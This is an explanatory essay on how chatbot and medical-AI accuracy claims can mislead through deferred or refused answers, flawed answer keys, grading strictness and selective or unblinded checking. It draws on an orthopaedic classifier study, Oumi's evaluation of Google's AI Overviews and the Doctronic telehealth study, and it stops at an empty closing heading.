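Deployers seldom publish what the declined answers would have been. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this for a text classifier, which is simpler than a chatbot. The classifier reads a clinical note in English, Hindi or Punjabi and assigns it to one of six categories, such as spinal, hip or unknown. Fixed rules then either accept the result or defer the note to a human. They defer it if the classifier's confidence is below 0.60, if the symptoms don't support the category, or if the text has a language problem such as mixed scripts. The researchers chose the 0.60 threshold on separate data before the test.

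The researchers tested the rules on 5,000 notes whose correct categories they already knew, so they could also check the deferred results. The counts are approximate because the researchers calculated them from rounded percentages.

| | Accepts everything | Accepts 72.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 3,575 | 3,051 |
| Wrong results accepted | 1,425 | 564 |
| Deferred | 0 | 1,385 |
| Accuracy among accepted results | 71.5% | 84.4% |
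| Right results as a share of all notes | 71.5% | 61.0% |

The rules withheld 861 wrong results and 524 right ones. As Ali and colleagues point out, the rise to 84.4% doesn't mean that accuracy improved over all 5,000 notes.

Deferral also made the languages look more equal than they were. When every result was accepted, accuracy was 73.2% for English and 69.5% for Punjabi, a gap of 3.7 points. Among accepted results, the gap shrank to 2.2 points (85.4% against 83.2%). But the rules deferred 30% of Punjabi notes and 25% of English ones, so when correct accepted results are counted as a share of all notes, the gap grew to 5.8 points (64.1% against 58.2%). A chatbot that refuses one group's questions more often could similarly appear to serve all groups about equally well.

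In this design, a clinician would review the deferred notes. For illustration, the researchers assume that reviewers would correct 70% of the errors they received, which nobody has tested. If reviewers also left correct results unchanged, about 84% of all 5,000 notes would end up in the right category, up from 71.5%. A chatbot that only tells users to look elsewhere has no such review stage.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the 71.5% starting point is oddly low. The same classifier averaged 87.9% on the full test set, and the researchers say they drew the 5,000 notes from that set at random. Accuracy on a random sample of that size would normally differ from the full-set average by about one point, not 16, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

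### How medicine counts inconclusive results

Some medical tests also fail to give a clear result in up to 40% of cases, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, part of a reporting guideline for diagnostic studies. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, separate invalid results, such as a contaminated urine sample, from valid but inconclusive ones, where the test worked but the result was not clearly positive or negative. Researchers can reasonably leave invalid results out of the accuracy calculation if the cause is unrelated to the disease and they report how many there were. They often leave out valid inconclusive results too, which is rarely justified. Reviews covering 1,156 diagnostic studies found that only 35% properly reported whether there were any inconclusive results.

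Shinkins and colleagues illustrate the effect with a scan for bladder cancer:

| Scan result | Cancer present | Cancer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

The scan is 99% accurate (627 of 636) when the 111 inconclusive results are excluded, but only 84% of all 747 results were correct. The researchers call the share of results that were conclusive (85%) the "test yield", which corresponds to a chatbot's answer rate.

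This layout is a three-by-two table. Pavlou and colleagues recommend analysing it by "intention to diagnose", a conservative rule that treats every inconclusive result as an error. An inconclusive result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. For the bladder scan, the rule lowers sensitivity from 94% to 88% and specificity from nearly 100% to 83%.

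Schütz (2013) applied the rule to CT scans of the heart's arteries in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a dissertation based on a 2012 paper with Schlattmann and Dewey. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26 gave enough detail to calculate the results both ways. In those, pooled sensitivity was 98.2% by the usual method and 92.7% by intention to diagnose, so the share of diseased patients the scan failed to identify rose from 1.8% to 7.3%. The effect can be larger in a single study. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025), 78 of 285 arteries were unreadable, and including them lowered accuracy from 87% to 66%.

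Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) argue in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that the intention-to-diagnose rule makes tests look worse than they are. They simulated studies of a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity in which 10% of results were missing. Leaving out the missing results gave almost exactly the true values, while the rule underestimated both by about 12% in relative terms. When they reanalysed the 26 heart studies with their own method, they estimated sensitivity at 98.0%.

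Their argument assumes that, among patients with the same true disease status, an unreadable scan would have been right as often as a readable one. If so, accuracy calculated without the unreadable scans correctly shows how well the test performs when it gives a result. A patient about to have the scan wants to know how likely it is to give them a correct diagnosis, and intention to diagnose is closer to measuring that. But the intention-to-diagnose figure can become outdated as equipment improves. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* (2024), a meta-analysis that also counted conservatively, attributes most of its non-diagnostic results to studies with older scanners.

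For chatbots, the assumption is plausible for server failures, which affect easy and hard questions alike, but not for refusals based on low confidence, which are meant to remove answers that are likely to be wrong. In the orthopaedic study, only 38% of the deferred results were right, compared with 84% of the accepted ones. Accuracy among answered questions is therefore a poor guide to how accurate such a system would be if it answered everything.

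The three-by-two table can be used unchanged for yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone qualifies for an allowance. The rows are "yes", no answer and "no", and the columns are eligible and ineligible people. Suppose 200 of 1,000 askers are eligible, and the chatbot gives no answer to 40 of them and to 60 of the other 800. It answers 90% of all askers, but only 80% of the eligible ones. Open questions need only one column, with counts of right answers, wrong answers and no answer. An intention-to-diagnose analysis then gives the share of all askers who got a right answer.

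### Limits when nobody graded the excluded questions

If a deployer reports how many questions it excluded but not how the chatbot would have done on them, a reader can still calculate limits. The EQUATOR Network describes a worst case, in which every indeterminate result counts as wrong, and a best case, in which every one counts as right. With *N* questions in total, *R* graded right and *U* excluded, accuracy on the full set must lie between

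*R* ÷ *N* and (*R* + *U*) ÷ *N*

For the invented chatbot with a reported accuracy of 90%, the limits are 72% (180 of 250) and 92% (230 of 250). The gap between the limits always equals the share of questions excluded, here 20%. The same calculation for the orthopaedic study, ignoring what the researchers knew about the deferred notes, gives limits of 61.0% and 88.7%. The true figure, 71.5%, was closer to the lower limit, as expected when a system defers its doubtful cases.

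The limits mean different things depending on why a question was excluded. If the chatbot refused, the user got no right answer, so the lower limit is the exact share of askers who got one. The upper limit only describes what might have happened if the chatbot had answered. But if the chatbot answered and the graders set the answer aside, perhaps because it was hard to judge, the user may well have got a right answer. Suppose that of 1,000 questions, the chatbot refused 100, the graders set aside the answers to another 100, and 720 of the other 800 answers were right. The deployer could report 90% accuracy, but between 72% and 82% of askers got a right answer.

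Grading answers to a random sample of the excluded questions narrows the range. In the earlier example, the cautious chatbot declined 200 of 1,000 questions, so its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Suppose the deployer switches off the refusals for a random 50 of those 200 and finds that 20 of the answers are right. The deployer can then estimate that 80 of the 200 would have been right, which puts accuracy on all 1,000 questions at 80%, give or take about three points.

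This is possible only if the deployer reports how many questions it excluded. A chatbot that answered 10 of the 250 questions and got 9 right would also be reported as 90% accurate.

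## What counts as a right answer?

Deployers and researchers judge chatbot answers against at least six reference standards:

- True of the world: the answer matches the facts, or the law in force.
- Faithful to approved documents: the answer matches the deployer's own guidance, whether or not the guidance is right.
- Supported by the cited source: the page that the answer links to backs up what it states.
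- Complete: the answer leaves out nothing that users need, such as an exception or a deadline.
- Suited to the asker's circumstances: the answer is right for this person, given the facts about them.
- The same as a professional's answer: it matches what a tax adviser, lawyer or doctor said in reply to the same question.

Evaluators use the word groundedness both for faithfulness to the documents a chatbot drew on and for support from the sources it cites.

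A tax question from an imaginary country shows how an answer can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. People there who rent out a parking space pay no tax on the income up to a yearly limit. In April the legislature raised the limit from 1,000 to 1,500, but the tax authority hasn't updated its guidance page. A user who made 1,200 this year from renting her space asks whether she owes tax. The chatbot, which can search the web as well as the guidance, replies that she owes nothing because the limit is 1,500, and links to a newspaper report of the change.

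| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| True of the world | Pass | The limit in force is 1,500 |
| Faithful to approved documents | Fail | The limit on the guidance page is still 1,000 |
| Supported by the cited source | Pass | The newspaper report gives the new limit |
| Complete | Fail | The answer omits that people who rent to their own employer can't use the limit |
| Suited to the asker | Pass | She rents to a neighbour, so the exception doesn't affect her |
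| Same as a professional's answer | Fail | The adviser who wrote the model answer relied on the old page and said she owed tax on 200 |

A careful grader could mark this answer right or wrong, depending on the standard. If the user had rented to her employer, the answer would also not have suited her situation, because she would have owed tax on all 1,200. An answer that she owed tax on 200 would then have been wrong in law, but it would have matched both the guidance and the adviser's answer.

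The person asking needs an answer that is true and suits their circumstances. Checking whether answers are faithful to approved documents is more useful to the deployer, because it helps locate a fault. If a false answer matches the guidance, the guidance needs correcting, and if it departs from the guidance, the model or the search went wrong. Evaluators can also combine standards, as Magesh and colleagues did with truth and source support in the legal study.

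### When the standard itself is wrong

Graders usually can't look up the truth directly, so they rely on a substitute such as an adviser's answer, a guidance page or a published answer key. The substitute is sometimes wrong. How this affects reported accuracy depends on whether the chatbot makes the same mistakes:

reported accuracy = true accuracy − share of questions where the chatbot is right and the standard is wrong + share where both are wrong in the same way

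Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the answer key is wrong on 5 of the 100. If the chatbot is right on all five, graders who follow the key will mark those answers wrong and report 85%. If it gives the same wrong answer as the key on all five, they will report 95%. Reported accuracy can therefore be above or below true accuracy by up to the key's error rate.

Errors in the answer key that are unrelated to the chatbot's own errors usually lower a good chatbot's score, because it gives many more right answers that could be marked wrong than wrong answers that could be marked right. When the key contains the same errors as the chatbot's answers, the score rises because those answers are marked right. This is likely when the deployer's staff write the key from the same pages that the chatbot searches, as the adviser did in the tax example. Someone who worked from the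 legislation instead would have noticed that the page was out of date. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't correct the inflated score.

Mistakes in answer keys can also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong answers from well-known test sets into later ones, whose makers had treated the original key as correct. A chatbot that scores well on several such tests may have matched the same wrong answer several times.

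The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. If no such method exists, the FDA suggests that researchers consider constructing one, for example by having an expert panel set criteria, ideally before collecting specimens. If that is also impossible, the FDA says they should report how often the new test agrees with the method it is compared with, and avoid the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity".

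In the FDA's worked example, a new test and an imperfect comparator give the same result for 211 of 220 people, which is 95.9% agreement. Measured against a true reference standard, both were right about 204 of these people and wrong about 7. The new test was also right about 8 of the 9 people on whom they disagreed, so it was right about 212 people in total, or 96.4%. Agreement was close to accuracy only because the 8 correct results it left out nearly equalled the 7 shared errors it included.

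The agency recommends reporting two figures:

positive percent agreement = positives on both tests ÷ all positives on the comparator

negative percent agreement = negatives on both tests ÷ all negatives on the comparator

In the example these are 90.9% (40 of 44) and 97.2% (171 of 176). They are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but have different names because the comparator may be wrong. The guidance discourages reporting overall agreement alone, because it can hide large differences. It describes two tests that each agreed with a comparator on 96.5% of 572 people, but one matched 68% of the comparator's positives and the other 98%.

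The guidance is non-binding and covers medical tests with two possible results, so chatbot deployers have no duty to follow it, but they could adopt its wording. A deployer that compares its chatbot with professionals, as the AI health service Doctronic has done with clinicians, measures agreement. "Our chatbot agreed with our advisers on 90% of questions" is a more modest claim than "our chatbot is 90% accurate". Readers would also need to know how often the advisers agreed with one another. If two advisers give the same answer only 85% of the time, a chatbot that matches one of them 85% of the time may be as good as the other. It may even be better than both, since a new test that is more accurate than its comparator will often disagree with it. The FDA warns that no statistical method can show from the disagreements alone whether the new test or the comparator is wrong.

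### Oumi's study of Google's AI Overviews

A study of Google's AI Overviews applied two of these standards to the same answers. The overviews are AI-written summaries that have appeared at the top of Google's search results since 2024. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test them, and its article also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that the AI company OpenAI published in 2024. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes an automated procedure:

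1. A program entered each question into Google through an automated browser. If no overview appeared, it tried again several times.
2. The program took a screenshot of the overview, and text-recognition software turned the image into text.
3. The program followed the overview's links and extracted the exact passages they pointed to.
4. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, judged whether the overview gave the answer in SimpleQA's key.
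5. HallOumi++, Oumi's own claim-checking model, judged whether the cited sources supported each claim in the overview.

Oumi ran the test in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model was writing the overviews, and again in early 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The second round gave these results:

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
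| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |
| Total assessed | 1,609 | 100% |

About 91% of the assessed overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Webb calls these 39% "trustworthy".

The two figures cover different parts of each overview. "Correct" refers only to the question asked, so an overview with the right date and two false remarks about something else would count as correct. The support figure covers all 4,876 claims, about three per overview, and the sources supported 67% of them. An unsupported claim may still be true. In the tax example, the chatbot's figure of 1,500 would have been true but unsupported if it had linked to the old guidance page.

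An overview can also be wrong when it links to a page that contains the right information. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the three links was to a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so the wrong answer had some support. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him.

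The 1,609 assessed overviews cover only 37% of the 4,326 questions. Google showed no overview for some of the others, and Oumi assessed an overview only if every link in it pointed to a specific passage that the program could find. Webb doesn't say how many questions were excluded for each reason. If Google links to exact passages mainly when it has found a good match, the excluded overviews may have been worse than the assessed ones, but nobody has checked. The Times described the analysis as covering 4,326 searches, which could lead readers to think the 91% applied to all of them.

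Only 158 questions produced overviews that Oumi could assess in both rounds. Between the rounds, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94%, a gain of about eight questions. The share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. These last two figures are shares of all 158 overviews, although the Miami Herald's version of the article and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* give them as shares of the correct overviews. Those shares would be about 42% and 60%.

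### Google's objections

Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark was old and full of errors, and that its questions did not reflect what people search for. Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* has the fullest version of Google's statement.

SimpleQA contains errors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), two trainers had to find the same answer to each question independently. A third trainer answered a random 1,000 questions and disagreed on 5.6%. OpenAI attributed half of these disagreements to mistakes by the third trainer or the grader and half to faulty questions, so it estimated an error rate of about 3%. If that rate holds for Oumi's 1,609 questions, the overviews' true accuracy was between about 88% and 94%. But OpenAI's method could not detect a mistake that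 all three trainers had copied from the same web page. An overview might contain the same mistake, and graders would then mark it right.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found more faults. They cut the original set to 1,218 questions by removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, among other steps. They then removed 145 of those (12%) because the sources conflicted, the question was ambiguous or the key seemed wrong. That percentage probably overstates the problem in the full set, because several earlier steps favoured questions that three leading models got wrong, and a model that gives the true answer to a question with a faulty key is marked wrong.

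These corrections raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier Google model. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. It rose from 54.0% to 56.5% when the researchers removed the 145 questions, and to 58.4% when they also accepted a range of values for numerical answers. If Google's objection applies equally to AI Overviews, the 91% figure is somewhat too low.

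Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the original and corrected benchmarks differ by no more than about 3%, and asked whether Oumi should have to use a dataset made by Google. The similar scores are weak evidence that the errors don't matter, because the effects of correcting the benchmark and making it harder roughly cancelled out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1% on the original and 58.4% after Haas and colleagues corrected the answer key. They then removed 73 more questions to make the benchmark harder again, and the model's score fell to 55.6%.

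The objection to AI grading also applies to Google's benchmark, since Haas and colleagues use a language model as the grader too. Webb answers it with a hand check of 25 correct overviews, which found that HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. Webb gives no error rate for the model that judged correctness, which the article calls GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, but that model had an easier task because it only had to look for a short known answer. Although 25 overviews are few, HallOumi's errors would have to be very common to explain the gap between 91% and 39%. If it misjudged one claim in ten, independently, about 27% of overviews with three claims would contain a misjudged claim, compared with a gap of 52 points.

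Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. SimpleQA was meant to be hard, so most of its questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. Haas and colleagues point out that 119 of the questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Maarten Sap, a language-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid", but defended tests by outsiders as a way to avoid conflicts of interest. Google's preferred benchmark has the same weakness because it consists of about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions.

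It isn't clear whether ordinary searches would give a higher or lower figure. The Decoder notes that OpenAI designed SimpleQA's questions for models without internet access. Questions that are hard to answer from memory may be easy for a model that can search, because each has a short, fixed answer somewhere on the web. A question about whether to worry about a symptom has no such answer. This difference between SimpleQA and ordinary searches most weakens the Times's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate multiplies Oumi's error rate by more than 5 trillion searches a year, as though every search produced an overview and users' questions were like SimpleQA's.

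Oumi's own account raises a more serious doubt about the 39%. HallOumi++ was given only the linked passages and the titles and addresses of the pages, so a claim counted as unsupported if its support was in another paragraph of the same page. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used such text, or other sources that it didn't cite. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of 55,393 trending searches, found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims, compared with about a third in Oumi's study. If each overview made three independent claims, a failure rate of 11% would leave about 70% of overviews fully supported, and a rate of a third would leave about 30%. The studies used different queries as well as different tests of support, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from how strict the tests were.

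### How far strictness moves a count

An experiment with AI medical scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations between doctors and patients, isolates the effect of grading strictness. Scribes don't give advice, so their error rates can't be applied to advice chatbots, but the experiment shows how much a grading instruction can affect results.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from 142 consultations. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 possible errors passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then reviewed each one, with instructions to dismiss it if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 errors, and about 31% of the notes contained at least one upheld error.

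The researchers then had one of the two models review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, under a different instruction. The model now had to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

| Instruction | Reviewer | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
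|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss if defensible | Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Dismiss if defensible | GPT-5.5 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Dismiss if defensible | Both, with a third model settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Uphold if worth correcting | Claude Opus 5 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A company could therefore report that either 72% or 3.5% of these notes were free of errors, depending on the instruction. Much of the difference came from faults that reviewers rarely counted as errors under the first instruction but usually did under the second. For example, the full panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading under the first instruction and 88.5% under the second. The second instruction also narrowed the gap between the best and worst scribe from about 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold, and two of the three scribes swapped ranks.

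Fox and colleagues write that neither figure is the true rate. Two clinicians judged small samples of the errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. They accepted nearly all the upheld errors and all 13 of the dismissed ones they saw, which suggests that doctors' own standard is closer to the second instruction. But they called 45 of the 46 items genuine errors, so they may have tended to accept whatever they were shown. Clinicians also disagree with each other. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether apparent errors in medical notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale like kappa's.

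A narrower change to the rule can also have a large effect. Fox and colleagues cite research by a scribe company in which the share of notes with a flagged problem fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. Oumi faced a similar choice with the overviews, because HallOumi++ has separate labels for "inferred" and "common knowledge" claims. The 39% would rise if such claims counted as supported and fall if they counted as unsupported.

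## Which answers were checked, and did the checkers know what the chatbot said?

Comparing an answer with a good reference standard takes time, often an expert's, so a deployer with thousands of answers may check only some of them. This does little harm if staff pick the answers at random. But the reported accuracy is biased if right answers are more or less likely to be checked than wrong ones, a problem known in medicine as partial verification.

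In medical studies, the test result itself often affects whether researchers verify it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans that look for the spread of cancer of the oesophagus. Doctors can take a biopsy from a bright spot on the scan, but if the scan shows nothing, they don't know where to take one. The researchers therefore verify only the positive results.

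Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and attaches a confidence score to each. Of the 700 high-confidence answers, 95% are right, and of the 300 low-confidence answers, 60% are right, so true accuracy is 84.5%. Staff check 400 of the high-confidence answers and only 50 of the others, perhaps because the confident answers are shorter. They find that 410 of the 450 are right and report 91.1%. This figure is 6.6 points too high, even though staff graded every answer they checked correctly.

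Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. It assumes that the unchecked cases in each group follow the same pattern as the checked ones, and fills in the rest of the table accordingly:

| Confidence | Answers | Checked | Right among checked | Estimated right among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 400 | 380 (95%) | 665 |
| Low | 300 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 410 (91.1%) | 845 (84.5%) |

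The correction uses the same weighted average as the one for query mix: 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%. In the medical version, the two groups are people with positive and negative test results, and the aim is to recover sensitivity and specificity. De Groot and colleagues explain that the predictive values need no correction if the test result alone determines who gets verified. Likewise, the 95% and 60% figures were correct, and staff erred only in how they combined them.

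The correction works only if, within each group, the checked answers are as likely to be right as the unchecked ones. If staff skip the low-confidence answers they find hard to judge, and 40 of the 50 they do check are right, the corrected figure is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80%, or 90.5%, which is still six points too high. A newer method, multiple imputation, uses everything on record about a case to estimate its missing result, so it could take account of an answer's topic and length as well as its confidence score. It also fails if staff skipped answers for a reason that nobody recorded. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't test for this with the data they have, because they would need the missing results to do so.

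A deployer can avoid the problem by choosing answers at random within each group. It can then check extra answers in the group where errors are common. If staff divided their 450 checks equally between the two groups, the corrected estimate would typically be within about two points of the truth, compared with about four for the 400–50 split.

### Ratings, complaints and escalated chats

Users check some answers without being asked, by rating them, complaining about them or asking for a human. A deployer may be tempted to treat the results as a sample.

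Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 80%. Most people with a wrong answer don't notice, so only 20 of the 200 complain. Another 8 people complain about a right answer because they dislike the rule it describes. If the deployer counts every answer without a complaint as right, it will report 97.2% accuracy. If it grades only the 28 answers that drew complaints, it will find that 8 are right, or 29%. The Begg and Greenes correction can't help, since whether people complain depends partly on whether the answer is wrong, which breaks the correction's assumption.

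Ratings have the same weakness, and they also depend on the user's judgment. Someone who asks whether they qualify for an allowance can judge whether the reply was clear and polite but usually can't tell whether it was right, so they may well rate a wrong "yes" higher than a correct "no".

Escalated chats, which the chatbot passes to a human, tend to be harder than average, so accuracy on them will usually be lower than accuracy across all chats. They also exclude errors that neither the chatbot nor the user suspected. Complaints and escalations are useful for finding faults to fix, but estimating accuracy requires a random sample from the whole log.

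### Checking some answers by a different standard

A deployer might check every answer but check some less thoroughly than others. Medical researchers call this differential verification. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether doctors could rule out a broken elbow by asking the patient to straighten the arm. Under the study's plan, patients who failed the test had an X-ray. Those who passed got a phone call 7 to 10 days later and had an X-ray only if their replies raised concern. The researchers then combined both sets of results as if a phone call and an X-ray were equally good at finding fractures.

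Contrary to the plan, 181 patients who had passed the test had an X-ray. De Groot and colleagues used their results to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone who passed. The estimated negative predictive value, the share of people passing the test who had no fracture, fell below the 97% that the test needed to be useful. This estimate assumes that the 181 were typical of the patients who passed.

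In the chatbot example, suppose lawyers compare the 300 low-confidence answers with the legislation and correctly pass 180. Junior staff compare the 700 high-confidence answers with the guidance pages. They pass all 665 right answers, but also 20 wrong ones that match an outdated page. The deployer reports 86.5%, which combines results from two standards. Accuracy by the legislation alone is 84.5%. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each standard. That would give 60% for the lawyers' check and 98% for the junior staff's, and a reader could see that the higher figure came from the easier check.

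A less expensive standard can be more useful. In suspected appendicitis, laboratory examination of the removed appendix can reveal a few inflamed cells, while follow-up shows whether a patient recovers without surgery. De Groot and colleagues note that recovery may matter more to a doctor deciding what to do.

### Rechecking only the failures

Discrepant analysis is a form of selective checking that can look especially thorough. A first grader marks every answer, and an expert then rechecks only those where the chatbot and the grader disagree, which means the answers the grader failed. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are really right, and the first grader marks them as follows:

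| | Answer really right | Answer really wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 760 | 80 | 840 |
| First grader fails | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The first grader's figure is 84%, four points too high. An expert who never makes a mistake then reviews the 160 failures and marks the 40 right answers among them as correct. This raises the figure to 88%, eight points too high. The error doubles because the expert corrected only the mistakes that lowered the score, and these had partly offset the 80 wrong answers that the first grader passed.

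If the expert makes no mistakes, the final figure equals true accuracy plus the wrong answers that the first grader passed, as a percentage of all answers. An expert who rechecked only the passes would instead make the figure too low, at 76%. The deployer can fix the problem with little extra work by also giving the expert a random sample of the passes. If 8 out of 84 sampled passes were wrong, the deployer could estimate that 80 of the 840 were wrong and correct the figure to 80%.

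### Checkers who have already seen the answer

Review bias, one of the two main faults that Ransohoff and Feinstein identified, arises when knowledge of the test result influences the diagnosis, or the reverse. A radiologist who knows that a blood test was positive may look harder for a tumour and be more willing to call a faint shadow a tumour. In incorporation bias, the test result is itself part of the evidence for the diagnosis. If a panel decides who has a disease from files that include the test results, the panel's diagnoses will tend to match those results.

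Suppose a tax adviser working alone would give the same answer as a chatbot to 80 of 100 questions. If the adviser reads the chatbot's answers first and is persuaded by 5 of the other 20, agreement rises to 85%. This may be an improvement if the chatbot was right about those five, but the deployer can't tell, because the adviser is no longer an independent check. If the adviser writes the reference answers by editing the chatbot's drafts, agreement may rise much further. Knowing that a machine wrote an answer can also lower the score, since a reviewer who distrusts AI may judge it more harshly.

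Graders have to read an answer to grade it. To limit bias, someone can settle the right answer before anyone involved sees the chatbot's, and graders can be kept from knowing who or what wrote the answer they are grading.

### The Doctronic study

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), a study of the AI health service Doctronic, had several of these faults but also followed some good practices. It examined 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. All the researchers owned shares in the company. Each patient first described their symptoms to the chatbot in writing. The chatbot asked questions and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, compared the two notes for each visit.

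| Comparison between the two notes | Result |
|---|---|
| Treatment plans compatible | 496 of 500 (99.2%) |
| At least one of the chatbot's top four diagnoses matched | 477 of 500 (95.4%) |
| Top diagnosis matched | 405 of 500 (81%) |
| Overall similarity | Average of 6.1 out of 10 |

A physician then reviewed the visits in which the top diagnoses did not match. The researchers counted 97 of these, although 405 matches out of 500 leave only 95. The physician preferred the chatbot's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9, decided the diagnoses were really the same in 36, and couldn't choose in 17.

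The clinicians had received the chatbot's note before the visit, which probably raised agreement. In all four pairs of notes that Hayat and colleagues reproduce, the clinician wrote "See intake" in place of some or all of the patient's history, apparently referring to the chatbot's note. One patient had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The chatbot listed a viral infection first and strep throat third, while the clinician diagnosed strep throat. Under "Plan", the clinician wrote only that they had reviewed the intake plan with the patient, who agreed with it. The judge marked the two treatment plans as compatible, which was almost inevitable because the clinician had adopted the chatbot's plan. This is one case of incorporation bias, and the published examples don't show how common it was.

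Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may have anchored the clinicians, and they suggest testing clinicians who haven't seen them. They also mention that clinicians could ask further questions and so sometimes knew things the chatbot didn't, which would instead tend to lower agreement.

The judge's instructions were also generous. Two plans counted as consistent if their core approach was similar, if one contained all the key elements of the other plus extra ones, or if only one included a test to confirm the diagnosis. The chatbot's plans covered several possible diagnoses, so they were likely to include whatever the clinician ordered. For a woman with a white coating in her throat, the chatbot suggested an antifungal for thrush, and penicillin if a test showed strep. The clinician prescribed only the antifungal, and the judge counted this as a match. A chatbot plan that added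 an unnecessary scan could also count as a match.

These instructions help explain how 99.2% and 81% can describe the same visits. At least 91 of the 95 visits with different top diagnoses must have had plans that the judge called compatible. Hayat and colleagues argue that treatment is better to compare, because diagnoses are often uncertain and what matters is whether the patient gets safe and appropriate care. That is reasonable when one note reads "viral infection" and the other "viral pharyngitis", since the treatment is the same. But under the rule, those cases count the same as ones where the chatbot's plan matched because it covered several possibilities.

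The judge was also sometimes too strict. For a man who had trouble swallowing, both notes recommended an endoscopy and omeprazole, yet the judge marked the plans as inconsistent. People checked some randomly chosen pairs while the team was developing the instructions, but the researchers don't report how many they checked or how often the judge was wrong, so readers can't correct for its errors.

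The physician reviewed only the mismatches, a method called discrepant analysis. Moving the 36 visits with equivalent diagnoses into the matched column would raise agreement on the top diagnosis from 81% to 88%. The physician did not look for false matches among the 405 matches, and the judge's instructions made some likely. For example, the judge had to treat "leg swelling" and "deep vein thrombosis" as consistent, although many swollen legs have no clot. If 36 of the matches were false, correcting both kinds of error would leave agreement at 81%.

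The physician also knew which notes were the chatbot's. Hayat and colleagues tried to hide this, but found that the chatbot's consistent style made its notes recognizable within a few pairs. This doesn't affect the 99.2% or the 81%, but it could have raised or lowered the preference for the chatbot (36% against 9%). A more definite problem is that the physician judged only the notes. One woman had pain in her side soon after treatment for a urinary infection. The chatbot suggested kidney stones or a kidney infection and listed tests for both, while the clinician wrote "flank pain" and advised ibuprofen and watching for other symptoms. The physician preferred the chatbot's note, which may well have been better, but nobody followed up the patients to find out what the woman had. The 35 chatbot notes the physician preferred also cover only 7% of all the visits.

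The study has several strengths. The researchers used consecutive visits, so they couldn't pick easy or flattering ones, although they excluded incomplete transcripts and don't say how many. The patients were real, whereas many studies of medical AI use written cases. The researchers also published the judge's exact instructions and some unflattering examples, disclosed their shares in the company, and wrote that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy". Without these disclosures, readers couldn't identify most of the study's weaknesses.

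### How the 99.2% was used in Utah

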